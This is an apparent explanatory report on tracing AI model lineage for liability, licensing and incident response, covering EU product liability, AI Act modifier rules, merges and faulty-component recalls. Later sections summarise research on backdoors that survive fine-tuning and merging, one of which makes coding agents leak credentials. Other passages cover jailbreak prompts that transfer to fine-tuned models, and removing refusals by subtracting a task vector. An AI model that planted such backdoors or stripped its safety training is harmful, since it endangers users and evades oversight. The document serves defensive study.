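The user can sue the company without knowing about V, because the manufacturer of a finished product is also liable for defective components it built in. Provenance matters if the company is insolvent and the user wants to claim from V's developer, or if the company pays and then wants V's developer to contribute. Under the directive, everyone liable for the same damage is liable for the whole amount, and whoever pays can claim a contribution from the others under national law.

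The manufacturer of a component is liable if the component made the finished product defective. A component can be any item, tangible or intangible, that someone integrates into a product. V easily fits this definition, but A and B fit it less well because they are no longer separate items in the assistant. A court could decide that the component is the merged language model, which the company made itself, and that A's developer is not liable. One could also argue that 60% of A is still in the product, and the text does not settle the point.

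In its defence, V's developer could try to prove that the fault lay in the assistant's design, for example because the company shrank photographs too much. It could argue that scientific knowledge while V was under its control was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. It could also argue that the defect probably did not exist when it released V, but if the encoder's weights are identical to the published file, any defect in those weights was already there at release.

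Licences for open models usually state that the developer provides the model "as is" and accepts no liability. Such a term cannot limit what an injured person recovers under the directive. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves, and a company that integrates a small software maker's product can agree not to claim the money back from that maker.

Hidden provenance also affects the deadline for suing. A claimant has three years to start proceedings from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. If the company conceals V's origin, the three years for suing V's developer may not start until somebody identifies V. However, claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, regardless of what the claimant knew.

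### The exclusion for open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist had made B and uploaded it for free, the hobbyist would not be liable, but the company that built B into a commercial product would be. According to the recitals, uploading software to an open repository does not in itself count as putting it on the market.

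Large companies that give away weights are in a less certain position. Supply can be commercial even when it is free, as in the recitals' example of software supplied in exchange for personal data. A company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid cloud service might be acting commercially, but the directive does not address this case.

The model's licence may matter too. The recitals describe free and open-source software as software that users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute, but many "open" models have licences that restrict commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission. The European Commission (2025) does not count such licences as "free and open-source" in its guidelines on the AI Act. Those guidelines do not govern product liability, but a claimant could cite them as a sensible reading of the same words.

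### Getting evidence from the defendant

Under the directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The photograph, the wrong answer and the hospital record should be enough to make the injured user's claim plausible. The user could then ask for the assistant's weights, the merge configuration file and the company's safety tests. To protect trade secrets, the court could let an independent expert compare the weights in private and report only the results.

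Tests on outputs may be useful at this stage, even though they are weak proof of descent. A company that has only queried a competitor's model could use a matching planted fingerprint to justify a request for the weights. It would have to make that request under national rules of procedure, because the directive's disclosure duty covers only claims for damage to people. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if A's weights were private and A's developer was not a defendant, the user might not be able to get those weights.

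The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

Another presumption, particularly suited to AI cases, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and add that a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to establish. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

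None of the directive's presumptions covers the origin of a component. A court may presume that the assistant was defective, but not that it contained V. Weight tests are best at proving that V was in the assistant, so the directive helps claimants most with the links that the tests cannot prove.

A court may also find a product defective without examining it if another product in the same production series has already been proven defective. The recitals illustrate this with life-sustaining medical devices. A lawyer could argue that two assistants with identical copies of V belong to the same series as far as V is concerned. That argument would be much weaker for two merges that contain different shares of A.

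### How far the member states have got

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, counted the countries at each stage with less than four months to go:

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Complete | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft legislation prepared | Twelve, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland |
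| First steps only | Seven, including France, Ireland and Austria |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria held a consultation on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill before its parliament on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret their existing law in line with it as far as they can.

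The directive allows little national variation, but Reed Smith found differences that could affect AI claims. Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the presumption, and that wording may conflict with the directive. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### Duties under the AI Act

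The AI Act regulates companies before anyone is harmed. A provider of a general-purpose AI model has to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not state when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, so the European Commission addressed this in guidelines published in July 2025.

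The general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. It measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. For most large language models, training takes roughly

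C ≈ 6 × P × D

operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold for modifying it would be 2.1 × 10²³. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

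Above the threshold, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. It has to document what it changed and summarise the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety duties.

The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has also amended the Act through a package called the AI omnibus, which pared it back and delayed a core part, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The one-third criterion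 comes from the guidelines, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

### Merging with almost no computing power

The compute test does not cover merging well. Computing 0.6A + 0.4B takes two multiplications and an addition for each weight, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. That is one ten-trillionth of the threshold in the example. The company behind the assistant would therefore not become a provider of the merged model under this test, however differently the model behaved from A and B. Someone could also use almost no computing power to remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, by subtracting a task vector.

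The guidelines' one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a merge below it had significantly changed a model's capabilities or risks. The FAQ makes this less likely because it specifies the same threshold and states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The second possible answer is that B's training compute counts in full. When a developer combines existing weights, the European Commission counts the compute used to train all of them towards the new model's cumulative total. If B's training counted as part of the modification of A, the total would far exceed a third, because it would include all the compute used to train the base. However, this rule appears in the instructions for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, where the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission does not expressly extend it to the one-third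 test.

Even for systemic risk, the rule is unclear about how to count shared ancestors. Suppose A and B were fine-tuned from the same base, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the fine-tuning took very little. Adding the totals for A and B gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, while counting the base once gives 6 × 10²⁴, below it. Counting it once makes more sense because it was trained only once. A company that did this would need to show that A and B share the base, and a weight test could provide that evidence. With distillation, the teacher's training does not count at all.

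Someone who merges models can still have duties under the Act in other ways. The company that sells the assistant is responsible for it as an AI system, even if it is not the provider of the model inside. And if an upstream developer supplied a model outside the EU and clearly excluded its use in the EU, whoever builds that model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. A company could therefore have duties it doesn't know about because a parent model was not declared.

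The Product Liability Directive has no compute threshold. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A merge that takes two minutes can meet both conditions. A company could therefore be liable as a manufacturer under the directive without being a model provider under the AI Act.

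A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part the modification did not affect. Someone who replaced only an assistant's vision encoder could use this defence if the language model were faulty. The defence would be difficult to use for someone who merged the language model with another, because merging normally changes every matrix. The company that sells the example assistant could not use the defence for V, because the company is the manufacturer of the whole product.

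### Expert evidence in American courts

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether others can test the method and have done so, whether it has passed peer review, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely experts accept it. Some state courts still rely mainly on general acceptance.

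The first version of the independence test does well on most of these points. Anyone can rerun it on public models, and its p-value is exact if its assumptions hold. An opposing lawyer would attack those assumptions, for example by asking about shared random seeds. The second version is easier to challenge because its p-value isn't guaranteed to be exact.

Estimates of each model's share in a merge are easier to challenge, because the method's published tests cover only three models. Instead of relying on the estimate, an expert could rerun the merge in front of the other side's expert, who could then repeat the arithmetic. The next-word test would face the hardest questioning, because it would have linked two Pythia models even though they were trained separately.

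All these methods are weak on general acceptance. Most date from 2025 or 2026, no standard protocol governs their use, and companies that sell provenance tools produced some of the evidence for them. A court could still admit their results, because *Daubert* does not require a method to meet every criterion.

Judges also exclude testimony when the conclusion goes too far beyond the data. An expert could probably tell a jury that the assistant and C share starting weights, but not that the company must therefore have copied C. The advisory note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702 warns forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective and could be wrong.

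No court appears to have published a ruling on whether a weight comparison is admissible. The accusations against Huawei and Upstage were argued on GitHub and in the press, and a ministry decided Naver's case under the rules of a contest. The closest precedents concern ordinary software. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an appeals court told judges to set aside the parts of a program dictated by efficiency or industry standards, then compare what remains. An investigator does something similar by subtracting whatever unrelated models have in common.

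### Licences in a merge

Licences for open models range from permissive ones, which mainly require users to keep a copyright notice, to ones with detailed commercial conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model made from it to begin the new model's name with "Llama" and to display the words "Built with Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission.

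Weight tests make a licence's naming term easy to enforce. If a model's weights match Llama's and its name does not begin with "Llama", that is enough to show a breach. But the term also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, and comparing weights could not reveal that kind of breach.

In a merge, the company has to satisfy every parent's licence at once. The example assistant might have these invented terms:

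| Component | Term in its licence | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Names of derived models must begin with the base's name | The company has to rename its language model |
| A | Keep the copyright notice | The company has to credit A's developer |
| B | No commercial use | The company cannot sell the assistant without B's developer's permission |
| V | Pass on a list of forbidden uses | The company has to add that list to its customers' terms |

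B's licence blocks the product even though B contributed less than half of the language model. Licences seldom set a minimum share, so in principle the term would apply even if B's share were 1%. It is unclear whether a court would enforce it at that level.

Some licence terms cannot be combined. Responsible-AI licences commonly require anyone who distributes the model to pass on a list of forbidden uses, while the GNU General Public License, a widely used software licence, forbids further restrictions. If A had one of these licences and B the other, no terms for distributing the merge would satisfy both. The company could run the merge privately, or ask one of the developers for an exception.

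A parent model's stated licence may be wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face tend to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's terms. If a developer takes a base model with commercial restrictions and relabels it as unrestricted, a company that builds on the relabelled model could follow its licence exactly and still breach the base model's. Tracing the ancestry beyond the declared parent would expose the problem before the company releases its own model.

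### Whether anyone owns the weights

A licence is much stronger if the developer has copyright in the weights. An American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, and a copyright owner can act against anyone who copies the software. Without copyright, the developer may have only a contract, which normally binds only those who accepted it. If a third party merged the models and the company received the result without seeing B's terms, B's developer would struggle to sue the company for breach of contract.

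The main argument against copyright in model weights is that no person chose them. An optimisation program set each number, and American law requires a human author. The expense of training is not grounds for copyright either. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory because effort without creativity is not enough.

Developers may have a claim to copyright in model weights because their many choices about data, architecture and training shape the result. Copyright also protects compiled programs, even though a compiler produces the binary code. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates text that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a first version of the weights. Fine-tuning may offer a stronger claim if the developer wrote the training examples, but that copyright might cover only the examples and not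 the resulting weights.

EU law also protects databases in which someone has invested substantially, but this right fits model weights poorly. It covers collections of independent items that users can access individually, and a single weight means nothing alone. The Court of Justice has also held that investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count.

If courts recognised copyright in weights, the type of match would matter, because copyright forbids copying but not independent imitation. A match on the second version of the independence test would not prove infringement on its own, because blocks retrained from random weights can also match. A position-by-position match, or a successful rerun of the merge, would be much better evidence. The developer claiming infringement would also have to show that the copied part was substantial, and no court has said how to judge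 this for weights that the copier has averaged with others.

### Who should answer for an upstream defect

European politicians are still arguing about how much responsibility AI developers should bear. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, the socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should be liable just as the maker of an exploding phone charger would be. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already has a full set of rules, according to Stanciuc. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) lists assigning responsibility along the chain of companies among the difficulties any new law would face.

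The best argument for holding upstream developers responsible is that one defect in a popular model can reach thousands of products, and the model's developer can find and fix it more cheaply than all the companies downstream. The developer has the training data and usually the most expertise. A company that merges models may be too small to compensate anyone harmed, and if only that company is liable, the upstream developer has less reason to test carefully.

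The argument against holding an upstream developer liable is that it cannot foresee or control what others do with its weights. It cannot recall downloaded copies, and it may never learn that someone has averaged its model with another. A developer that earns nothing from a release might stop publishing if each copy could lead to a lawsuit, and researchers and small companies would lose the most. The company that sells the product chose the parts, decided what the product was for and could have tested it.

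These arguments are not equally strong for V and A. V's developer released a finished part, the company used it unchanged for its obvious purpose, and anyone can test whether the defect was in the published file. If V's developer supplied it commercially, it is reasonable to make that developer share the cost. A's developer has a much better defence, because the company changed how A behaves by mixing it with B, and a fault in the resulting model may not exist in either A or B.

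Upstream liability could also encourage suppliers to record more honestly which models they used. A company that can recover part of a payout from V's developer has a financial reason to name V and keep proof of the exact version it used. It has no such reason if the directive exempts V's developer as a hobbyist. Naming B would only draw attention to the breach of B's licence.

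## Using provenance when an upstream model proves faulty

Suppose V's developer confirms the fault from the medicine-label case: the encoder produces almost the same vectors for "0.5 mg" and "5 mg". Any product with a copy of V may now misread doses, and V's developer may never have heard of most of the companies that sell them. Someone has to find these products, check which ones really have the fault, and get them fixed. A reasonable order of work is:

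| Step | Who can do it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the faulty checkpoint | V's developer | Every released version of V, with hashes |
| Search declared records | Anyone for public records, each company for its own | Model cards, bills of materials, published code |
| Scan models with no declared parent | Hosting sites and researchers for public models, each company for private ones | Weights, or many queries for a weaker test |
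| Test the matches for the fault | Anyone who has suitable test inputs | Usually queries alone |
| Contain the fault | The company running the product; a hosting site can stop downloads | Control of the service or the download page |
| Repair or replace the component | V's developer for V, each company for its own product | Weights, and data for any retraining |
| Notify users | Each seller; V's developer can also warn the public | Customer contacts |
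| Correct the records | Whoever published each record | The publisher's account and signing key |

A company that already knows it uses V shouldn't wait for the scan before it acts. It can switch off picture input the same day.

### Naming the faulty checkpoint

V's developer has to find out which versions have the fault. If the fault persists in every checkpoint after it first appears, the developer can find the first faulty checkpoint by binary search, which takes six tests for 64 checkpoints. The developer should then publish the hash of each affected file and of each matrix inside it, because repackaging a file changes the file's hash but not the hashes of its matrices.

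Papers and model cards often name only the family of an upstream model, so a reader can't tell which release the developers used. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) gives the example of OLMoE-1B-7B-0924 and OLMoE-1B-7B-0125, two releases whose names differ only in the date at the end.

### Searching declared records

Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a system that connects the records developers scatter across public documents. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, reads a model's technical report, its model and dataset cards, and its code. The agent matches each name to the most specific version that the evidence supports, and must cite a passage for every dependency. It then repeats this process for each upstream model and dataset it finds.

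The researchers applied ModSleuth to four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. It recovered 1,060 dependencies that passed a later check, and some dependency chains were eight steps long. The best of four general-purpose AI tools recovered 314 from a single prompt. Most of the difference came from Olmo 3 and Nemotron. On DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 dependencies and the best of the other tools found 46. Another Claude model checked the dependencies, and the researchers acknowledge that the two could share errors.

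Adding what ModSleuth found in separate investigations of upstream models brought the total to 1,654 dependencies:

| Kind of dependency | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a dataset | 813 | 49.2% |
| Evaluation, experiments or borrowed methods | 463 | 28.0% |
| Generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data | 350 | 21.2% |
| Weights inherited from another model | 28 | 1.7% |

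A weight scan could detect only the last of these. SmolLM3, for example, was trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages filtered by a classifier. That classifier was trained on ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model that SmolLM3's model card doesn't mention. If those ratings proved badly wrong, SmolLM3 might need checking, even though the two models are connected only through training data.

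ModSleuth can't find undocumented reuse, because it reads only what developers have declared. A secretive developer will therefore appear to have fewer dependencies than an open one. ModSleuth also traces a finished model back to its sources, whereas V's developer needs to find the products that use V. That would require building dependency graphs for many products in advance, then following the links in reverse. Even then, the search would miss the many models on Hugging Face whose uploaders never named a parent model.

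### Scanning the undocumented models

Suppose 200 undocumented models remain after the search and ten of them descend from the faulty model. A scan detects 95% of descendants and has a 1% false-positive rate. On average it gives:

true matches = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false matches = 190 × 0.01 = 1.9

About 83% of the matches are therefore real. Narrowing the candidates by architecture and release date before scanning helps to keep that proportion high.

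The 1.9 false matches do little harm, because the next step is to test each match for the fault. Missed descendants are a bigger problem. The scan misses an average of 0.5 of the ten descendants, but if its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of missing at least one.

An incident team should therefore accept weaker matches than an accuser would. Suppose a looser threshold detects 99% of descendants and raises the false-positive rate to 5%. The scan now gives 9.9 true matches and 9.5 false ones. The chance of missing at least one descendant falls from 40% to about 10%. If each match takes half a day to test, the eight extra matches add four days of work, which is worthwhile for a serious fault. The same threshold would be unacceptable for accusations of copying, since nearly half of the companies accused would be innocent.

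If the weights are private, a scan has to rely on outputs. Nikolić and colleagues suggest identifying vulnerabilities as one use for their next-word test. The test could help with a faulty language model, but not with V.

### Why a descendant may not have the fault

Ancestry describes where a model's weights came from, but a product is exposed only if the fault can occur in it. A descendant of V might not be exposed if a later developer retrained the layers responsible or if the product never accepts pictures. An unrelated encoder might have the same fault if its developer trained it on the same badly labelled images.

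The difference matters even more for a fault in a fine-tune. If A's fine-tuning had introduced the error, a relatedness test on A would also match the base, B and C, although none of these would be exposed to the error. A fault in the base could reach A, B and C.

Chang and colleagues warn that a new publisher's name or another round of training doesn't show that a model is free of its parent's problems. They cite research in which deliberately constructed hidden behaviours passed from a teacher model to a student through distillation, so even a model that doesn't reuse its parent's weights may need testing.

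For V, the decimal-point test with pairs of labels is enough. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model, is much harder to test for because it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft points out in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that such models behave normally under almost all conditions. Good results on ordinary tests are therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, unless the tester knows the trigger.

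### Whether faults survive fine-tuning

Most of the evidence on persistence comes from backdoors, because researchers can plant one and measure how often it still works. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen models that write software. When triggered, it made the model try to send private credentials to an outsider. The researchers then trained the models further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, first by fine-tuning them on examples of good work and then by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

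| Model size | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the task, the rate of the behaviour in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 inputs, so a rise of that size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14).

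These averages also come from attacks in which the attacker made no special effort to help the backdoor survive later training. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to resist such training, the backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The results for the largest model are less realistic, because a developer who ran a standard software benchmark would probably have rejected the version with the backdoor. It solved only 6.7% of the tasks, compared with 33.7% for the original.

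Other studies give very different survival rates:

- *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that one simple kind of backdoor almost vanished after fine-tuning on clean data, falling to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another. A different kind still worked about half the time.
- In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so its performance gave no warning.
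- ServiceNow, a business software company, writes in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* that a backdoor in a base model survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data.

The differences are unsurprising because the studies used different models, triggers and amounts of training. Since the results vary, an incident team can't tell whether a fine-tuned model is affected without testing it.

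The test needs enough attempts to catch a weakened fault. If the fault now appears in 8% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 36 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 2%, the team needs 149 attempts for the same chance.

Unintended weaknesses can persist through fine-tuning too. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that prompts designed to get past a pretrained model's safety training worked better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed for unrelated models did.

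### Whether faults survive merging

Merging a faulty model with others can weaken the fault. Direct measurements for accidental faults are hard to find, so the best substitute is research on planted fingerprints, which are technically backdoors, but harmless ones. Some fingerprints nearly disappeared when models were merged in equal shares, but MergePrint's could survive when the fingerprinted model made up only 10% of the merge. A small share therefore doesn't guarantee that the fault is gone.

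Merging can also activate a fault that testing the parent models would miss. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that lie dormant in one parent until it is merged, and recommends checking models before and after merging. Changing the merging method may not remove inherited safety weaknesses. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that merged models built on the same pretrained model can share a weakness regardless of the method used to merge them.

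None of this weakening applies to V in the example assistant. The company copied V whole, so the fault in the encoder is exactly as strong as in the original.

### The cost of missing a small share

A scan's average detection rate can hide poor performance on merges. Suppose eight of a faulty model's ten descendants are ordinary fine-tunes, which the scan always detects, and the other two are merges in which the faulty model has a 10% share. If the scan detects each merge three times in four, it still detects 95% of descendants on average, and all the ones it misses are merges.

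Those merges may also matter more than their shares suggest. Here is an invented comparison in which merging cuts the error rate tenfold:

| | Faulty model used whole | Merge with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of wrong doses | 1 in 1,000 questions | 1 in 10,000 questions |
| Questions about doses per day | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong doses per day | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong doses in 30 days | 30 | 150 |

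If the scan misses the merge and nobody notices for a month, users receive 150 wrong doses, whereas checking a false match would have taken half a day. Popular merges are a realistic concern. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models on Hugging Face had on average 30% more influence, measured by their descendants' downloads, than their unmerged siblings. An incident team should therefore rank undocumented models by their number of users and what they are used for, as well as by similarity score.

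### Containing and repairing the fault

A hosting site can stop new downloads of a faulty model. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face had disabled a repository that impersonated an OpenAI model and installed software that steals information from Windows computers. A site can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so each company still has to contain the fault in its own product by returning to an earlier version, disabling a feature or having people check risky answers.

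Knowing the recipe of a merge can make the repair cheap. Suppose the fault is in A and its developer releases a corrected version, A′. The company behind the example assistant doesn't need to start again, because it can compute:

repaired model = old model + 0.6(A′ − A)

This gives exactly 0.6A′ + 0.4B, apart from rounding. If the company had trained the merge further, the same correction would keep that training, but the result would only approximate a proper repair and would need more testing. For a TIES merge, rerunning the whole merge is safer, because changing A can alter which changes TIES keeps from B. The formula requires A's share, so a company that has lost its configuration file would first have to recover the proportions.

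Replacing V takes more work. The connector learned to translate V's vectors, and a new encoder may represent pictures quite differently, so the company would probably have to retrain the connector. A lightly corrected V might work with the existing connector. Either way, the company should repeat the decimal-point test on the finished assistant as well as on the new encoder.

The notice to users should list the affected product versions, the dates they were in service and the kind of answer that may be wrong, so that someone who photographed a label in March knows to check the dose. Each company then needs to issue a new bill of materials with the replacement's hash. It should keep the old record, because a user harmed before the repair may need to prove which encoder was in the product.

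### Identifiers and advisories

Software companies have dealt with faulty upstream components for decades, using tools that suit model weights in some respects but not others. When someone finds a flaw in a program, it usually receives a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, and the maker publishes an advisory listing the affected and corrected versions. A company whose product contains the flawed part but is not at risk can say so in a standard machine-readable statement called a VEX.

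| Tool | What it does for software | How far it works for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Product identifier | Names an exact package and version | A hash or package URL identifies an exact file, but not its fine-tunes or merges |
| Flaw identifier | Gives everyone one number for the same flaw | Whether faults in weights should have CVE numbers is disputed |
| Advisory | Lists affected and corrected versions | A developer can publish one, but can't list descendants it doesn't know about |
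| "Not affected" statement | Explains why a product is safe despite containing the part | Possible in principle, but the standard reasons mostly concern code |

NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that weights should rarely receive CVE numbers. A CVE has to describe a weakness that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and NVIDIA thinks most attacks on models exploit either normal model behaviour or poor design in the surrounding application. Users could not act on a CVE number issued for each model that a hostile prompt can trick. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for deliberately backdoored weights, because the fault is then specific to an identifiable file.

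The CVE system works well for flaws like CVE-2026-4372. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, a malicious entry in a model's configuration file could run an attacker's code on any computer that loaded the model. The flaw was in Transformers, the library that loads the model, so the CVE number is assigned to that library.

NVIDIA's argument is convincing for weaknesses that nearly all models share, but less so for V. The decimal-point fault is specific to particular files and V's developer can correct it, which are good reasons to give it an identifier even if it isn't a security flaw. The identifier doesn't have to be a CVE. Mend's documentation page *Risks in AI models* explains that the security company already issues its own identifiers for individual models that its researchers confirm contain malicious components. But an identifier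 from one vendor is of limited use in an incident involving dozens of companies, because they all need to search for the same one.

Statements that a product is not affected need the most adapting. Typical reasons in a VEX are that the vulnerable code is absent or that an attacker cannot reach it. Neither reason fits a merged model, because the faulty parent's weights contribute to every answer even though the parent is no longer a separate part. A company could instead report a test result, such as no errors on 500 pairs of labels. If the pairs represent real use, that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The statement should also name the exact version tested, since further fine-tuning could change the result.

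### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Published accounts of investigators using lineage to find affected models in a real incident are hard to find. The nearest case concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway ML released in October 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that it had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

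The Stanford researchers recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures, according to Courthouse News. Applying this recommendation requires checking both whether a model is derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and whether it has adequate safety measures.

Runway removed the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, as ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The child-safety organisation Thorn wrote that November, in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), that models based on it were still the most popular means of generating abuse images in the dark-web communities Thorn studied. None of these accounts describes anyone comparing weights to find the derivatives.

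Removing a faulty model from a hosting site can make its descendants harder to find, because it breaks the references from models whose developers declared it as a source. The site should therefore block downloads of the weights but keep the page, with the model's name, its hashes and a warning, so that those references still work.
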